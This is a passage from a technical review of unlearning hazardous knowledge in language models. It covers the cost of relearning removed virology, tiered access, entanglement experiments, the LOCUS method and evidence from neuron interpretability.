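Reversing the loss was also cheap. Further training on the removed proteins restored the largest model's viral sequence prediction after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. The smaller 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs on the hardest group of viruses, so the computing needed rises with model size. A vaccine laboratory could easily afford this retraining, and so could an attacker with the same data and skills. Maiwald and colleagues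 conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them.

### Giving different users different models

The privacy theorems assume that everyone receives the same released object. A developer who controls access can instead give the public a reduced model and trusted users a fuller one, for example with GRAM's switchable modules. The benign-loss inequality still holds for each model separately, but the loss now falls only on people without trusted status, and not on, for example, a vaccine designer with access to the fuller model.

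What the developer takes on in return is the risk that the fuller model reaches the wrong person. Suppose it reveals a 2-bit secret completely and the public model reveals none of it. If an attacker obtains the fuller model with probability q, by passing an identity check or stealing the weights, and q doesn't depend on the secret, then

average leakage to the attacker = 2q bits

At q = 1%, this is 0.02 bits. With a single model for everyone, allowing 0.02 bits of leakage would lower the minimum benign loss by only the same amount. With two models, trusted users avoid the loss entirely at the same average leakage, so separating users gets around the bound.

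However, the average obscures the worst case, in which an attacker gets through and learns both bits. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Theft is worse than a mistaken approval because any number of attackers can use a single stolen copy, and the developer can't withdraw it.

In 2026, Anthropic used tiered access for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April, it gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. In June, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards sort requests rather than people, so a defender whose legitimate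 question looks dangerous may get the weaker model's answer. Here too, an average over all users would barely reflect the loss.

Some objections to tiered access concern the people it shuts out. Checks on identity and employment favour staff at large institutions over students, independent researchers and scientists in countries that the developer knows little about. If 95% of the specialists who need the fuller model get it, the average loss is small, but the other 5% bear the entire loss. Tiered access also lets a private company decide whose research may go ahead, possibly including research by its competitors or critics.

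Approved users may also misuse the answers, pass them on or lose control of their accounts, so Sankar and colleagues' warning that every user is potentially an adversary applies to them too. Within the trusted group, the developer still has a single release that must serve both honest and dishonest people. The problem is smaller there only because the group is smaller and the developer can monitor it and revoke access.

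The alternatives to tiered access have drawbacks too. Removing the knowledge from every model takes it away from all specialists, including those an identity check would wrongly reject, and leaving it in a public model gives it to every attacker. Tiered access seems most attractive where few people need the knowledge and the developer can identify them reliably. Advanced virology fits these conditions better than cybersecurity, where people without formal credentials often find and report flaws.

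Tiered access also works only if nobody else releases an equally capable model without restrictions. Maiwald and colleagues warn that, without better safeguards, models with public weights may keep spreading the dual-use abilities of frontier systems within a few months of those systems' release. The restriction would then mainly delay wider access. A delay of a few months could help someone repairing software, but it may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

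## Whether entanglement sets the price of removal

Unlearning usually does the most damage to the subjects closest to its target, and the usual explanation is entanglement. But this pattern alone doesn't show that overlap causes the damage, or whether the overlap is in the knowledge or in the network. Earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning algorithm. Making a forget set more like the retain set increases the overlap both in the subject matter and inside the network, so either could explain any extra damage. Comparing algorithms on one model shows which does the least damage, but not how the model itself affects the damage.

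### Six models trained on the same articles

Wybitul and colleagues instead kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The biology articles contained the knowledge to remove. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed the adjacent set, and all other articles formed the retain set.

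The team varied the overlap with selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from labelled biology text to a few reserved parameters. Developers would normally delete those parameters after training, but the team left them in place. They applied masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training steps and trained it normally before that.

The team then checked that masking had reduced the overlap. They ran 1,024 passages from each set through a model and averaged the final-layer activations for each passage, which gave one point per passage. They compared the clouds of points using three measures. The first divides the spread within the clouds by the distance between them, the second compares the clouds' average positions after a mathematical transformation, and the third calculates how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the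 other. By all three, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of masked steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into three that were more entangled and three that were less.

The team then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) trains on retained text while raising the error on biology text, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains only on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. RMU scrambles the model's activations on biology text. For each method, the team tried four to six settings, with five runs of each, and plotted the retain-forget frontier, the curve showing the smallest loss of retained performance at each level of forgetting.

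The table compares the models at the same level of forgetting, defined as a rise of 0.4 in prediction error on biology. At that level, a model gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. Each figure is the damage to the least entangled models as a share of the damage to the model trained without masking.

| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
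|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 25% (4 times lower) | About 25% (4 times lower) |
| WDR | About 77% (1.3 times lower) | Lower, but error bars overlap |
| RMU | About 25% (4 times lower) | No clear order |

The error bars for WDR also overlapped on the retained subjects, which makes that result weak. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled models, although it was in the more entangled group on the three measures. RMU did so little damage to adjacent subjects that Wybitul and colleagues could not tell whether the models differed.

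### How much of the damage was avoidable

All six models trained on the same articles and so had the same overlap in subject matter, so the fourfold difference must come from the models. At this level of forgetting, about three-quarters of the damage that WGA and RMU did to retained subjects in the ordinary model was avoidable.

The remaining quarter may be avoidable too. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out only the biology articles, general knowledge improved, so removing biology doesn't seem to require a loss in history or geography. The 7% penalty on neighbouring subjects is some evidence that the knowledge itself overlaps.

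Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. The most obvious is where biology knowledge is stored. Masking concentrates it in the reserved parameters, and unlearning might do less damage simply because its target is in one place. The unlearning methods were not given that location, but gradients could still have led them to it.

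The evidence on entanglement also comes from few models. The team trained only one model for each share of masking, and the error bars reflect only the repeated unlearning runs, so chance differences between the trained models could account for some of the pattern. The three measures show how easily the final layer distinguishes biology passages from others, but two subjects that are easy to tell apart there may still rely on the same mechanisms in earlier layers. The team also measured damage relative to each model's own starting point, so the results leave out any performance lost to masking during training.

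The choice of method mattered far more than entanglement. RMU did on the order of a hundred times less damage to retained subjects than WDR, whereas reducing entanglement lowered the damage at most fourfold. But the experiment measured forgetting only by the error on biology text and did not test how quickly the models relearned it. RMU tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, so part of its advantage may come from removing less knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that model-level entanglement increases the damage done by stopping a model from using knowledge, but weaker evidence about the damage done by removing that knowledge from the weights.

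### Links among the facts to be removed

The facts a developer wants to remove also overlap with one another. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, examined whether these links predict which facts survive unlearning. They drew a graph of 1,296 characters, places and other entities from the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear together, and a similar graph of 1,550 entities from Wikipedia articles about United States senators. They scored each question by the names in it:

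score = Σ (times the question mentions the entity) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central entity)

A question that mentions a central character once, and another character two steps away once, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

The team tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One, called WHP after an earlier paper on forgetting Harry Potter, trains the model to give generic continuations in place of specific ones. The other, GA+KL, raises the model's error on the forget set and penalizes changes to its other answers. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after WHP. After GA+KL, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25.

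Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. They also suggest that WHP changes the answers but leaves the connections intact. If they are right, overlap can make a fact easier to remove with gradient ascent but harder to remove with WHP.

The reversal is less certain than its consistency suggests. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. WHP also removed little in some cases. The largest model's accuracy on questions about senators fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%, so it is unsurprising that the original pattern survived.

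The team tested for causation by rewording questions to name more or fewer entities without changing the meaning. When they raised the score of low-scoring questions, recall rose from 11% to 69% after WHP and fell from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. When they lowered the score of high-scoring questions, recall fell from 74% to 12% after WHP and rose from 37% to 62% after GA+KL. But a question with more names also contains more clues, so the test shows that wording affects recall without isolating how the network stores the fact.

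Some of the results also conflict with the reversal. Before the rewording, models treated with GA+KL answered 37% of the high-scoring questions correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest. Of the four styles of wording used, the one with the highest average score produced more correct answers than the plain question in all eight GA+KL comparisons. The links between facts may well affect what leaks, but the direction of the effect remains uncertain. The study measured recall of the forgotten facts rather than damage to retained ones, so it is evidence of how complete a removal is and only indirectly of how much utility is lost.

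### Facts learned early and facts learned late

The cost of removal may also depend on when the model learned the fact. By the theorem about multimodal models in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, a developer can remove fine-tuned facts at no cost by restoring the earlier weights, but removing facts from the main training always costs something. The second case rests on three assumptions:

- Moving the weights by a distance d changes the score on the unwanted facts by at most K·d.
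- The original model is close to its best on retained knowledge, so a small move improves the retained score by at most ε₀ per unit of distance, to a first approximation.
- Every move of distance d, in any direction, leaves the retained score at least μd²/2 below that first approximation.

To lower the score on the unwanted facts by γ, the weights must move at least γ/K. Combining this with the other two assumptions gives

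loss of retained performance ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

The paper also requires ε₀ to be less than μγ/(2K), which makes the right side positive. If K = 1, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.05, lowering the unwanted score by 0.5 causes a utility loss of at least 0.025, and lowering it by 1 causes a loss of at least 0.15. Doubling the reduction raises the minimum loss sixfold because the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

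The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption, which implies that no set of parameters serves only the unwanted facts. If such parameters existed, a developer could change them without affecting anything else, which the assumption rules out. The theorem therefore assumes model-level entanglement and derives the resulting loss of utility, but it can't show that real models are entangled in this way. The paper describes the assumption as strong and presents the result as conditional.

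In the fine-tuning case, restoring the old weights causes no loss of utility relative to the model before fine-tuning. But if the same fine-tuning also taught the model something useful, restoring the old weights removes that as well. Restoring them is also possible only if the developer kept the old weights or the update.

In the paper's experiments, models forgot invented people and landmarks, which they had just learned by fine-tuning, much faster than real ones. With the unlearning method NPO, most of the invented knowledge disappeared in the first pass through the data. But the speed of forgetting doesn't show how much other knowledge the models lost. The experimenters also added and removed the facts with low-rank adapters, so unlearning only had to cancel a small, recent change. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed very little knowledge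 and others severely damaged the model.

The paper's tests on knowledge of real people, landmarks, cars and fruit show more directly how much removal damages retained knowledge. On the older of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained examples cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target concepts from 74.9% to 4.3% with images and from 79.9% to zero without them. Accuracy on image questions about retained concepts fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. Performance on some other retained questions improved because the method trains on retained answers, so even in these tests the measured damage depends on which questions are used.

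### What implanted facts can test

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* reviews eight earlier multimodal benchmarks, six of which implant the target facts by fine-tuning. TOFU does the same for text with facts about invented authors, as did the experiment on private postcodes. Good results on such tests may not carry over to virology, which a model learns from many documents during its main training and which is connected to much else it has learned.

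Bad results are more informative than good ones. In DUSK, unlearning damaged facts that appeared in both the forget and retain data, while retraining preserved them. If a method fails that test, there is little reason to expect it to remove hazardous biology without damaging harmless biology.

Researchers who invent the facts they implant can also decide how much the benign ones reveal about the secret, so they can calculate I(U;S) exactly, which they can't do with real subjects. Recently added facts are easier to remove, but researchers could avoid this problem by mixing the invented facts into the main training text.

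### Looking for a separable part of the network

The theorem's strongest assumption would fail if a hazardous capability had its own part of the network. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, looked for such a part in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same topic and format, one with hazardous intent and one with benign intent. They swapped a component's activations between the two prompts and measured how much the model's preference for the correct WMDP answer changed.

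The most influential 20% of components accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model, and the top 40% accounted for 70% to 79%. If every component mattered equally, these figures would be 20% and 40%. The capability is therefore concentrated, but about half of the effect comes from the other 80% of components.

Das and Roy also found that eight directions in the activations captured about 76% of the variation between hazardous and benign prompts. They compared the hazardous directions with those that retained text uses:

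overlap = average of cos² θ

where the θ are the angles between the two sets of directions. The overlap is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if the retained directions contain all the hazardous ones. It ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32. This is low enough to leave room for selective editing, but probably well above coincidence. If retained text used 40 of 4,000 dimensions, for example, random hazardous directions would have an average overlap of 0.01.

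Their method, LOCUS, edits only the influential components and avoids the directions that the model uses for retained text. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. WMDP accuracy is the average over biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and retained performance is the edited model's performance on general tests as a share of the original model's.

| Method | WMDP accuracy (%) | Retained performance (%) |
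|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 87.4 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3 | 91.2 |
| Editing representations | 42.9 | 94.0 |
| LOCUS | 38.9 | 95.8 |

Results on the other two models were similar, with WMDP accuracy at about 40% and 41% and retained performance at about 95%. The comparison with gradient ascent supports the view that much of the usual damage is avoidable. But random guessing scores 25%, so LOCUS removed only about five-eighths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

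Removing the remaining hazardous knowledge may reduce retained performance much more. In a separate test, Das and Roy varied the share of parameters that their method could edit. Editing 1% lowered WMDP accuracy by 20.9 points and reduced retained performance by 3.9. Editing 5% lowered WMDP accuracy by only another 2.4 points and reduced retained performance by another 4.3. Their main result retains more performance at a similar WMDP score, so the full method may lose less performance for each further drop in WMDP accuracy.

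The general tests also can't show whether LOCUS spared introductory virology, the kind of knowledge that RMU damaged in Yi-34B. Because the paired prompts differ in intent, some of the directions may reflect how the model recognises a dangerous request rather than where it stores the answer. Further training on the removed subject restored much of the capability, though more slowly than after the other methods. So LOCUS found a part of the network that matters a great deal to the capability but doesn't contain all of it.

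The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) permits only edits along directions that retained text hardly uses. If γ is the cutoff for how much retained text may use a direction, the total change in the retained activations is at most √γ times the size of the edit. But if the overlap is complete, so that all the activations for hazardous text lie in directions that retained text uses more than this, no permitted edit can change them. The developer can raise the cutoff to permit more edits, but this weakens the guarantee for retained text. The limit is specific to one network's activations, and another network could represent the same facts in directions that are easier to separate.

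### Neurons that rarely mix unrelated concepts

Many interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have thought that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If this were common, removing a model's knowledge of virology could damage its knowledge of unrelated subjects. Several studies from autumn 2026 suggest that it is rare.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable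 Basis*, found that most neurons in a similar model have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, although some mix unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

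These findings make it more likely that, when removing virology disrupts algebra, the cause is the unlearning method rather than the network's packing of concepts. They are less useful for related concepts, where the overlap matters most. According to Cammarata, neurons grow from one pattern into neighbouring ones, so a neuron for the Titanic may also respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Smaller image models had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into more specific neurons in larger models. By analogy, a small language model might use the same neurons for a harmless and a dangerous property of a virus, while a larger one might separate them. This could help explain why, in Kale and Harris's tests, RMU separated harmful from benign uses better in larger models, though nobody has tested the connection.

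Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Removing a dangerous fact may therefore mean altering neurons that represent harmless related concepts.

Their 1% figure also counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, whereas unlearning can affect every use of the neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings: text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and text about the Gospel of John. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

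Even if neurons are clean, features could overlap elsewhere in the network. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that networks pack many features together in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information to one another. Larger networks also use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

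So far, neurons have been more useful for checking unlearning than for improving it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning of the WMDP cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

### What better training would leave behind

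The benign-loss inequality separates the cost that comes from the knowledge from the cost that comes from the model. When the overlap I(U;S) is larger than the permitted leakage ε,

benign knowledge lost = (I(U;S) − ε) + excess

The part in brackets is the same for every model that leaks ε bits. The excess is whatever else the model loses, and better training or unlearning can reduce it.

Suppose benign knowledge reveals 30 bits about the hazardous knowledge and the developer permits 10 bits of leakage. The developer must then remove at least 20 bits of benign knowledge. If unlearning an ordinary model destroys 100 bits, 80 of those bits are excess. Training that cuts the excess to a quarter lowers the total loss to 40 bits, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5. Further improvements can at most halve that loss, to the 20-bit minimum. After that, the developer can save more benign knowledge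 only by accepting more leakage or giving different users different models.

No experiment has yet measured both parts. Wybitul and colleagues varied the model but kept the subject matter fixed, and they removed all of biology, most of which is harmless. A fuller test would train models from scratch on invented facts with several known levels of overlap, and use masking to vary the entanglement at each level. It would also need to measure what remains in the weights, since a method that only hides the secret could seem to do better than the bound allows. If the least entangled models still lost more benign knowledge as the overlap in the facts increased, that would be evidence of a loss that better training can't prevent.
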